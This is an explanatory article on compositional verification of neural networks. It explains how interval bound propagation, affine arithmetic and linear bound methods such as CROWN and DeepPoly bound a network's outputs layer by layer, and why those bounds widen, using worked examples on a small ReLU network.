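# Compositional verification of neural networks: bounding a deep network from bounds on its layers

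## What does it mean to verify a network from its layers?

Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves within stated limits for every input in a set, usually an infinite one. Compositional verification does this one layer at a time. A program computes bounds on the first layer's output, uses them to bound the second layer's output, and continues through to the final layer. Each layer is simple enough to analyse on its own, even when the whole network is too complex to analyse at once. However, the computed bounds are usually wider than the true range of outputs, sometimes too wide to prove anything, and much of the research in the field concerns this gap.

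### A network and a query

A feedforward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer applies an affine map to a list of numbers, meaning that it forms weighted sums of them and adds constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write the output of one neuron as σ(w · h + b), where h is the output of the previous layer, w and b are fixed by training, and σ is the nonlinear function. The most common σ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, max(0, z), whose input z is called the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU is active when it passes a positive z through unchanged and inactive when it returns zero. Without the nonlinear functions, the network would be a single affine map, and its largest value over a box of inputs would be easy to compute from the coefficients. With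 ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear: the input space divides into flat-sided regions, and the network follows a different affine formula on each.

One small network is enough to show most of what follows:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

The first layer computes two pre-activations, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and applies a ReLU to each. The second layer adds the results to get y. We can find the exact range of y by considering each possible combination of signs of z1 and z2.

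| z1 = x1 + x2 | z2 = x1 − x2 | Formula for y | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 or more | negative | x1 + x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | 0 or more | x1 − x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, z2 is negative, so x1 is less than x2. Since x2 is at most 1, the sum stays below 2. The same argument applies to the third row with −x2 in place of x2. The top row reaches every value from 0 to 2 as x1 moves from 0 to 1 with x2 = 0. The exact output range is therefore [0, 2].

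A verification query consists of an input region X and a condition C on the output. It holds if every input in X gives an output that satisfies C. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls X the precondition and C the postcondition, as in program verification, and calls an input in X whose output violates C a counterexample. For the example network on its full square of inputs, the query "y ≤ 2" holds, but "y ≤ 1.99" fails, with the input (1, 0) as a counterexample.

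For real networks, the hard part is often finding a C worth proving. Albarghouthi points out that full correctness cannot be proved for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat. But one can state mathematically that a slight change to the picture should not change the label. This property, called robustness, is the standard case in the field. For example, a greyscale image of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The input region is every image within ε of it in each pixel, with ε = 0.1, say, and the condition is that the network gives all of them the same label. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls such a property local, since it concerns only the neighbourhood of one test image. Global properties are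 stronger, but they need inputs with a plain meaning. Albarghouthi's example is a controller that steers an aircraft away from intruders by picking the action with the lowest score. If the intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and slow, and the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500.

A query about labels can be restated as one about numbers. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Class A wins on all of X exactly when, for every other class B, the difference "score of A minus score of B" stays above zero on all of X. The final layer is normally affine, so this difference is also an affine function of the previous layer, and the verifier can bound it directly. (Many classifiers end by turning scores into probabilities, which does not change their order.) With ten classes, the query requires nine lower bounds. Bounding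 the difference is better than bounding each score separately. If one class has score y + 0.5 and another has score y, with y from the example network, the separate ranges are [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2], which overlap even though the difference is 0.5 everywhere.

### Why testing and exact search fall short

Testing can refute a query by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove that a query holds. In the example network, which has only two input variables, the false claim that y ≤ 1.99 fails at about one in 400 input points, so a hundred random tests would miss all of these points more than three-quarters of the time. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, took an image of the digit 8 with 84 bright pixels and let each of these brighten independently by any amount up to full white. In 64-bit arithmetic this allows more than 10^1154 different images. Their analyser, which works layer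 by layer, proved in a single run that a convolutional network labels all of them as 8. Deliberate attacks search more cleverly than random tests do, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write that attacks, like testing, cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

An exact answer is possible in principle by checking cases, as in the table above. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is affine, and a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, determines whether that case contains a counterexample. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the worst case as 2^n cases for n ReLUs. The networks in that paper belong to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and have 300 ReLUs each, which makes up to about 10^90 cases per network. The researchers still proved several properties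 of these networks, using a solver that postpones the case distinctions and often needs only a few. The worst case is therefore not typical, but a verifier is not guaranteed to avoid it.

There are strong reasons to think that no better algorithm will remove the problem altogether. Katz and colleagues, who introduced that solver in *Reluplex* (2017), stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found errors in the proof. For instance, one component of the construction was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. Their corrected proof is short enough to explain here.

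The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three given statements ("X is true", "Y is false") to hold. 3SAT is NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for all its instances would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known. The network has one input xi in [0, 1] per variable. For each variable, the output includes the term ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2), which is the distance of xi from 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when xi is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts a ReLU that equals 1 if all three statements are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output cannot exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The query "the output stays below n/2" therefore holds exactly when the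 clauses have no solution. A fast verifier for all such queries would also be a fast solver for 3SAT, even though the network has only one hidden layer and one output.

Even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also showed that, under a standard conjecture about how long 3SAT takes, the naive method of listing all the network's linear regions is essentially the best possible in the worst case. Its running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers, n neurons per layer and d inputs, so networks with few inputs are easier, but the exponent still grows with the number of inputs. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, any method that is fast on all networks must give very loose bounds on some of them.

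A verifier is sound if it never rules out a behaviour the network can produce, so that whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts with a proof or a counterexample. Methods that encode the network exactly as constraints for a solver are both sound and complete, as the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) notes, but their running time can become impractically long. An incomplete verifier is sound and usually fast, but it returns only "proved" or "don't know". Researchers are reluctant to give up soundness, because a proof that might be wrong is worth little more than a test.

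### The composition principle

Layer-by-layer verification relies on the following fact. Let f1 be the first layer, f2 the second and X the input region. If a set S1 contains f1(x) for every x in X, and a set S2 contains f2(s) for every s in S1, then S2 contains the output f2(f1(x)) for every x in X.

To prove this, let x be any point in X. By the first assumption, f1(x) lies in S1. By the second, S2 contains the value of f2 at every point of S1, so it contains f2(f1(x)).

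Repeating the step covers a network of any depth. If the last set lies inside C, the query holds. The proof does not depend on ReLUs, training or the shape of the sets, so a verifier can use any shape that a computer can store and propagate through a layer. Boxes are the simplest, while other methods use slanted shapes that capture how neurons vary together. For the same reason, a new type of layer needs only its own bounding rule.

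The principle guarantees that the bounds are sound, but not that they are tight. If S1 is the whole plane and S2 the whole number line, both assumptions hold for the example network, but the only conclusion is that y is some number. Even when S1 is smaller, it usually contains some points that the first layer never produces. The second layer's rule has to cover those points as well, and the excess can grow with each further layer. If the final set extends outside C, the part outside may consist entirely of outputs that the network cannot produce. Gehr and colleagues show this on a toy network whose last step is a ReLU. Their analysis proves the intended label, but it could not have proved that the first output is at least zero, which is obvious from the formula.

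People were proving programs correct from their parts long before they verified neural networks. Albarghouthi traces the approach to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a factorial program correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and then combining the lemmas. Scientists had long used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers, to track how measurement errors add up. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot generalized this idea into abstract interpretation, which replaces a program's possible values with a simple shape that contains them, and each instruction with an operation on shapes that never loses a possible value. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this to small networks and showed that whenever the simplified network is safe, the real one is too. The survey *Automated Verification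 of Neural Networks* (2018) dates the field from their paper. In 2018, AI2 introduced rules for the common layer types and a theorem that composing them is sound, and it handled networks of up to 53,000 neurons.

Networks are in one way easier to analyse than ordinary programs because they typically have no loops. A loop forces an analyser to find a shape that stays valid however often the loop runs. But networks have an enormous number of nonlinear steps, and Singh and colleagues observe that the classical shapes of program analysis suit them badly for that reason. The basic scheme of pushing bounds through the network layer by layer has not changed since. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute guaranteed limits on how much each input feature contributes to a prediction.

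### Stable and unstable neurons

An affine map alone is easy to bound. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, those whose pre-activation z can take both signs over the input region. A ReLU is stable if z keeps one sign over the whole region. If z is never negative, the verifier can replace the ReLU with z, and if z is never positive, it can replace the ReLU with 0. Both replacements are exact and remove a case distinction.

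In the example network, both z1 and z2 run from −2 to 2 over the full square, so both neurons are unstable. If the input region shrinks to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both pre-activations lie between 0 and 1.5, so both neurons are stable and the network is y = 2·x1, with exact range [1, 2]. With x1 and x2 both in [0, 1], z1 is never negative but z2 still runs from −1 to 1, so only the first neuron is stable. Smaller input regions tend to make more neurons stable, which is one reason robustness is easier to prove for a small ε than for a large one.

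In a deep network, the verifier does not have the true range of a pre-activation, only bounds computed from those of earlier layers. If these bounds are too wide, the verifier has to treat some stable neurons as unstable, so loose bounds in an early layer make the bounds in later layers even looser.

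## How do intervals pass through a network, and why do they widen?

The simplest shape to pass through a network is a box, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a box for each layer in turn. It applies interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalised in the 1960s, to neural networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods.

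### The algorithm

Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and each input xj lies within a radius rj of a centre μj. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Moving xj from its centre to the better end raises the sum by |wj|·rj, whatever the sign of the weight. The smallest value lies equally far below the centre. The new box therefore has

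centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends of each interval, and [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as tanh. The midpoint and half-width of each new interval become the centre and radius for the next layer.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) say in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Most of the computation in a pass is multiplication by weight matrices, and IBP multiplies twice per layer, by W for the centres and by |W| for the radii. A program that works directly with lower and upper bounds needs four multiplications to get the same result,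 because it has to separate positive weights from negative ones.

On the example network, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the calculation takes three steps.

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| Pre-activations z1 and z2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| After the ReLUs | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| Output y | 2 | 2 | [0, 4] |

The exact output range is [0, 2], so the IBP interval is twice as wide as necessary. IBP proves that y ≤ 4 but cannot prove that y ≤ 3, even though y never exceeds 2. Such a gap can make a robustness proof fail. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small two-layer classifier in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one. The IBP bound allows the wrong class to score 0.6 above the right one, so the proof fails even though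 the network is robust.

### The dependency problem

Each step in the table is as tight as it can be when taken alone. The pre-activations range from −2 to 2, the ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2, and two numbers that vary independently over [0, 2] can add up to 4. But the two hidden neurons do not vary independently. The first reaches 2 only when x1 = x2 = 1, where the second is 0. The pairs of values they can produce fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The box around this triangle has twice its area, and the bound of 4 comes from the box's corner at (2, 2), which no input reaches. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the values that IBP admits as "individually feasible but not jointly realizable".

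Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. When a variable appears several times in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate quantity. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) give an extreme example in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*. For x between 2 and 5, interval arithmetic places x − x between −3 and 3, although it is always 0. Rump (1999) points out in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems* that there is no overestimation if every variable appears only once. IBP therefore finds the exact range of each output of a single affine layer, where every input enters each sum once. *InTAct* (2025), a method for training one network on a series of tasks, gets exact bounds by handling only one affine layer at a time. In the example network, however, x1 and x2 each reach y by two routes.

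This widening comes from the way IBP adds intervals, not from the ReLUs. On the smaller region with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both neurons are stable and the exact output range is [1, 2]. IBP puts each hidden neuron in [0, 1.5] and the output in [0, 3], which is three times as wide as the exact range. In the true sum, +x2 from one neuron cancels −x2 from the other, but IBP adds the widths of these two terms.

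Mao and colleagues express this loss by comparing two radii. For two affine layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, the exact output radius is |W2W1|r, while IBP computes |W2||W1|r. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel. In the example, W2W1 is (2, 0), so x2 has no effect on the output, but |W2||W1| is (2, 2).

A smaller input region does not remove this loss. If the region around (0.75, 0) shrinks to a tenth of its size, the true output interval and the IBP interval both shrink to a tenth, so the IBP interval is still three times as wide as the true one. Stolfi and de Figueiredo show the same for the formula x(10 − x). For x in [3, 5], interval arithmetic gives [15, 35] instead of [21, 25], which is five times too wide, and the ratio is the same for x in [3.9, 4.1]. A small ε still makes a proof more likely, because even a loose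 interval may then be narrow enough not to cross the limit.

Some of the loss is easy to avoid. Two consecutive affine maps compose into one, so the program can multiply their matrices before computing any bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, merging the last layer with the comparison between two class scores. For the earlier pair of scores, y + 0.5 and y, the weights on both hidden neurons then cancel and the difference is exactly 0.5, whereas separate IBP bounds would allow a first score as much as 3.5 below the second. The program cannot merge hidden layers this way when an unstable ReLU lies between their matrices.

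IBP also loses information at unstable ReLUs, because it drops the link between a neuron's pre-activation and its output. For a pre-activation z in [−2, 2], the true input-output pairs lie on a bent line that is flat up to zero and rises after it. The two intervals allow every point in the rectangle [−2, 2] × [0, 2], including an output of 2 for an input of −2.

### The wrapping effect

Geometrically, the same defect explains why bounds get looser with depth. The first layer of the example network reflects the input square, rotates it by 45 degrees and stretches it into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). IBP can only use boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so it encloses the diamond in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which has twice the area. This square extends exactly as far as the diamond along both axes, but the second layer adds the two coordinates, so it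 measures along a diagonal, where the square extends twice as far as the diamond.

This widening is called the wrapping effect. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give its simplest example, a square rotated by 45 degrees, whose upright enclosure is wider than the original by a factor of √2. One rotation does little harm, but Rump considers a program that repeats it. After two rotations the square is back in its original position, but the computed box is twice as wide. After 100 rotations the box is 2^50, or about 10^15, times too wide.

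One partial remedy is to give the enclosing shape more faces. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* adds faces in the directions that the next layer's weights stretch most, because an overhang in those directions widens the bounds most. Each extra face requires solving another optimisation problem.

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) describes wrapping as a special form of dependence that arises in long chains of nested operations on a few variables. The effect was familiar from computing orbits and other trajectories, where each time step encloses the result of the one before. Interval arithmetic can fail on such a chain even when the true calculation is well behaved. When Stolfi and de Figueiredo repeatedly apply one function to its own output, the true values quickly settle at about 0.559, but the computed intervals grow without limit. They attribute this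 growth to the overestimation factors of the individual steps, which tend to multiply. A network is also such a chain, and *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) concludes that deep networks are particularly prone to this problem.

The number of operations alone can make intervals too wide to be useful. Rump used interval arithmetic to run Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, on random matrices, starting with no uncertainty except rounding error. The radius of the last computed entry was about 10^−13 for a matrix with 10 rows and 0.03 for one with 50 rows, and at 60 rows the computation broke down. None of the matrices was especially sensitive to errors.

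### How fast the boxes grow

The amount of wrapping depends on the size and sign of the weights, and Neumaier warns that a complete analysis is possible only in simple cases. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about one such case, a network of k layers with n neurons each and no ReLUs, in which every weight matrix is a random orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space without changing distances. They chose this case because such matrices are a natural starting point for training a deep network.

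Let the input box have radius 1 in every coordinate. By the IBP rule, the radius of a neuron in the first layer is the sum of the absolute values of its n weights. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of around 1/√n. More precisely, the average absolute value is close to √(2/π)/√n, as for a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. Adding n of these gives a radius of about

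√(2n/π).

When n is large, all the neurons in the layer have nearly this radius, so the new box is close to a cube again. The next layer multiplies its radius by the same factor, and after k layers the IBP radius is about (√(2n/π))^k.

A chain of rotations and reflections is itself a single rotation or reflection, so the true set of outputs is always the original cube in a new position. The smallest upright box around it has a radius of about √(2n/π), whether the network has one layer or fifty. For n = 100, the factor is close to 8, and the numbers are as follows.

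| Layers | IBP radius | Radius of the smallest correct box | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 3 | 510 | 8 | 64 times |
| 5 | 32,000 | 8 | about 4,000 times |

With 1,000 neurons per layer instead of 100, the overestimate after five layers is about 400,000 times.

The theorem leaves out ReLUs, but a rough calculation indicates that with them the interval widths would still grow exponentially, though more slowly. A ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero. With n = 100 and no added constants, nearly all neurons are unstable under the IBP bounds, so the growth factor drops from 8 to about 4 per layer. The true range stays below a fixed limit at any depth, because orthogonal matrices and ReLUs never move two points further apart.

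Training changes the weights, so the theorem does not predict exactly how much the bounds loosen in a trained network. But exponential loosening is not limited to orthogonal matrices. Mao and colleagues also find it in linear networks at the start of training, and Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, describe IBP bounds in general as weakening exponentially with depth. They add that most studies that encode a network exactly for a solver still use IBP for the pre-activation bounds the encoding needs, because it is simple.

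### Keeping the formula instead of the interval

On affine layers, the loss disappears entirely if the program carries a formula from layer to layer and computes an interval only at the end. Affine arithmetic does this. As Stolfi and de Figueiredo set it out, the program stores each quantity in the form

a0 + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + … + am·εm,

where a0 is the centre and each ε is a noise term, an unknown number between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share the same noise terms, and this is how the program keeps track of how they vary together. To add two quantities, it adds their coefficients term by term, so x − x comes out as exactly zero. To turn a formula into an interval, it takes the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients.

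On the region where both neurons of the example network are stable, the inputs are x1 = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 and x2 = 0.5·ε2. The hidden neurons are then

z1 = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.5·ε2,
z2 = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 − 0.5·ε2.

Their sum is y = 1.5 + 0.5·ε1. The ε2 terms cancel, so the interval is [1, 2], which is exact, whereas IBP gave [0, 3]. Affine arithmetic multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so it computes |W2W1|r. For the five orthogonal layers with 100 neurons each, it gives a radius of about 8 instead of 32,000. Boetius and colleagues note that linear bound propagation, which also carries formulas through the network, is also exact on a chain of affine layers.

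Tracking noise terms takes more arithmetic than IBP. An image of 784 pixels that vary independently needs 784 noise terms, so each neuron has 784 coefficients instead of the single radius that IBP stores. The program has to multiply all of these coefficients by the weights at every layer.

An unstable ReLU bends within its input interval, so no affine formula can match it exactly. The program uses an affine function that stays close to the ReLU over the interval and adds a new noise term large enough to cover the biggest error. The old noise terms completely determine that error, but the program treats the new term as independent of them, so some of the dependency problem returns. The possible joint values of quantities that share noise terms form a shape called a zonotope, and this way of handling the ReLU is called the zonotope method of network verification.

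Nonlinear steps can make affine arithmetic worse than plain intervals. Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of squaring a number between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range [1, 9], while basic affine arithmetic gives [−1, 9], which includes zero and would therefore prevent a later division by the square. They carry both the affine formula and the interval, so the result is never worse than with intervals alone.

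Krukowski and colleagues tested how much the formulas help on trained ReLU networks, mainly image classifiers for digits and small photographs. They chose inputs near the boundary between two classes and compared the output boxes from IBP and affine arithmetic with the smallest box around the outputs of 1,000 random points from the input region. The smallest correct box must contain this sampled box and fit inside any sound one. On the medium and large digit classifiers, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled box, so it must have been close to exact. IBP gave far wider boxes, and even for fairly small perturbations its bounds on a class probability were often just 0 and 1.

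The same experiments also included doubleton arithmetic, a technique from trajectory computation that stores accumulated errors in a rotated coordinate system. Its bounds were about as tight as those of affine arithmetic, but its running time grows with the cube of the layer width, which made it too slow for the larger networks. The gap between IBP and the two tighter methods was smaller for networks trained with IBP bounds in the loss, and it narrowed further with larger training perturbations.

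## How do linear bounds keep what intervals lose?

Affine arithmetic is exact on affine layers but not at unstable ReLUs. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Each neuron then lies between two linear functions of the neurons before it, and a program can substitute these functions into one another until only the network's inputs remain. The best-known versions are CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), and DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019).

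### Two lines around a ReLU

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and call its output a. The possible pairs (z, a) form a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this line is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides are

a ≥ 0,
a ≥ z,
a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last side is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which never drops below the ReLU between l and u. If z is negative, the ReLU is 0, and the line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is zero or positive, the ReLU is z, and the line is at least z when z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). This simplifies to −l·z ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

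This is the triangle relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit it to a 2017 paper by Ehlers and note that it is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU. For z between −2 and 2, as in the example network, the triangle has an area of 2, while IBP's rectangle has an area of 8.

The triangle has two lower sides, but a program that substitutes formulas into one another would have too many bounds to track if it kept both. In the example network, y = a1 + a2, where a1 and a2 are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. With two lower lines for each neuron, y already has four lower bounds: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Singh and colleagues point out that a sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p of them. A general solver for linear programs can handle the whole triangle without listing these combinations,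 but when Zhang and colleagues ran one for every neuron of some small networks, it was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

CROWN and DeepPoly therefore keep a single lower line, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Every such line is sound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. There is no similar choice for the upper line, because any other straight line that stays above the ReLU from l to u also stays above this one.

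### Substituting back to the input

In the example network both pre-activations run from −2 to 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1 for each neuron. The upper bound on y takes three substitutions:

y = a1 + a2
≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2.

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. IBP gave 4, and the true maximum is 2. The bound improves on IBP's because x2 cancels when the program adds the formulas for the two neurons. IBP has already turned each neuron into an interval by then.

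Both coefficients in y = a1 + a2 are positive, so an upper bound on y needs an upper bound on each neuron. A negative coefficient reverses this. To bound the difference d = a1 − a2 from above, the program takes the upper line for a1 and the lower line for a2. With lower lines of slope 0, this gives

−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 ≤ d ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

so d lies between −2 and 2, which is exact.

In a network of any depth, the program starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backwards, carrying a row of coefficients A and a constant c. At an affine layer Wx + b, it adds Ab to c and replaces A with AW. At a ReLU layer, it uses the sign of each coefficient to choose the upper or lower line, adds the coefficient times the line's constant to c, and then multiplies the coefficient by the line's slope. When only inputs remain, it evaluates the formula over the input region. For a box with centre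 μ and radius r, the largest value is Aμ + |A|r + c, which is the interval calculation from IBP, done once at the end instead of at every layer.

Other input regions need only a different last step. For example, Zhang and colleagues give a closed formula for all inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of an image. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) covers text in which an attacker may replace a limited number of words with synonyms. It finds the worst combination of replacements with dynamic programming, which builds up the answer word by word.

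Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network whose first layers are exactly the example network. It then has a second hidden layer, which applies a ReLU to y and another to d, and one of its outputs is

s = ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1.

The program has found that y lies in [0, 3], so the first ReLU is stable and equals y. The second is unstable and is bounded above by the line 0.5d + 1. The table traces the upper bound on s back to the inputs. For each stage, it shows the value the program would get if it stopped there and substituted the intervals it has at that stage.

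| Substituted back to | Upper bound on s | Value if evaluated there |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer pre-activations | y + 0.5·d + 2 | 6 |
| First-layer outputs | 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 + 2 | 6 |
| First-layer pre-activations | 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 4 | 6 |
| Inputs | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

IBP gives 7 for the same output, and the true maximum is 5, at x1 = x2 = 1. Going back to the inputs helps here because z1 and z2 cannot both be 2, and only the formula in x1 and x2 reflects this.

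The method also works for smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, for which Zhang and colleagues derive bounding lines. These functions curve upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Where the function curves downwards over the whole interval, the straight line between its endpoints is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. Where the interval includes both kinds of curve, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve further right, at a point the program finds by binary search. This made the running time about 20 per cent longer than for ReLU networks.

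### The cost of bounding the hidden layers

The upper line depends on l and u, so the program needs bounds on every hidden pre-activation before it can bound the output. These are easy to compute for the first layer, since IBP is exact on a single affine layer. For later layers, finding them is itself a bounding problem, and looser bounds give a looser relaxation. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). If the computed bounds on z are [−2, 2] when the true range is [−1, 1], this gap doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the area of the triangle quadruples.

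CROWN and DeepPoly treat every hidden neuron as if it were an output, running a separate back-substitution from each neuron, layer by layer, starting with the second layer. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, bounding one layer means multiplying an n × n table of coefficients by up to m weight matrices, which takes on the order of m·n³ operations. Zhang and colleagues calculate a total of m²n³ for all the layers. IBP needs only on the order of m·n² operations, so CROWN and DeepPoly need about m·n times as many, or several thousand times as many for seven layers of 1,024 neurons. On a network of that size, CROWN took about 17 seconds per image on one processor thread. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, each of which would need its own bounds.

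A faster compromise uses IBP for the hidden layers and back-substitution only for the output. Xu and colleagues calculate that it takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the network per class, compared with about one per neuron for full back-substitution. For a ten-class network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, that is roughly 10 passes instead of 6,000. But IBP's loose bounds make the triangles in the later layers large.

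Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes all these methods as one algorithm with a setting for how many layers to substitute back from each layer. Setting it to zero everywhere gives IBP. Substituting back from the output alone gives the compromise, often called CROWN-IBP, and substituting back from every layer to the input gives CROWN. Intermediate settings are also possible. Singh and colleagues suggest full substitution for selected neurons only. Tang's algorithm also computes the IBP interval at each layer and keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, so substituting back can never make a bound worse.

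### Choosing the lower slopes

That precaution is necessary because linear bounds can be worse than intervals. In the example network, let the lower lines have slopes α1 and α2. Substituting back gives

y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

Over the input square, the minimum of the right-hand side is −(α1 + α2) − |α1 − α2|, which equals minus twice the larger slope. If both slopes are 0, the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. If both are 1, the bound is −2, although a sum of two ReLUs is never negative and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.

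CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. This area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

The area changes linearly with α, so its minimum is at α = 1 if u is larger than −l and at α = 0 if u is smaller. This rule makes sense for a single neuron, since a ReLU that is mostly active resembles the line z and one that is mostly inactive resembles the line 0. In the example network, however, u = 2 and l = −2, so every slope gives the same area of 4. CROWN uses α = 1 in such a tie, and DeepPoly uses α = 0. On the full input square, CROWN's bounds on y are therefore [−2, 3] and DeepPoly's are [0, 3], even though most researchers treat the two methods as equivalent. In the deeper network above, CROWN on its own would also count the ReLU applied to y as unstable, although y is never negative.

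A slope of 1 is sometimes better than a slope of 0. Suppose x1 lies in [0.25, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both pre-activations then range from −0.25 to 1.5, and the smallest possible y is 0.5. The area rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives the lower bound 2·x1. The minimum of this bound is 0.5, the same as the true minimum of y. With both slopes at 0, the lower bound is only 0.

Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing the slope by comparing CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For each test image, they searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove that the network would not switch to a randomly chosen wrong class. CROWN's ε was on average 21 per cent larger on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits and 26 per cent larger on a seven-layer classifier of small photographs. CROWN took about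 twice as long as Fast-Lin on both networks.

The area rule sets each neuron's slope without accounting for what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes to suit the particular bound being computed. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. The program starts from CROWN's slopes and computes the output bound. It then uses automatic differentiation, the same method that computes gradients in training, to find how the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearest end. It then recomputes the bound and repeats the process.

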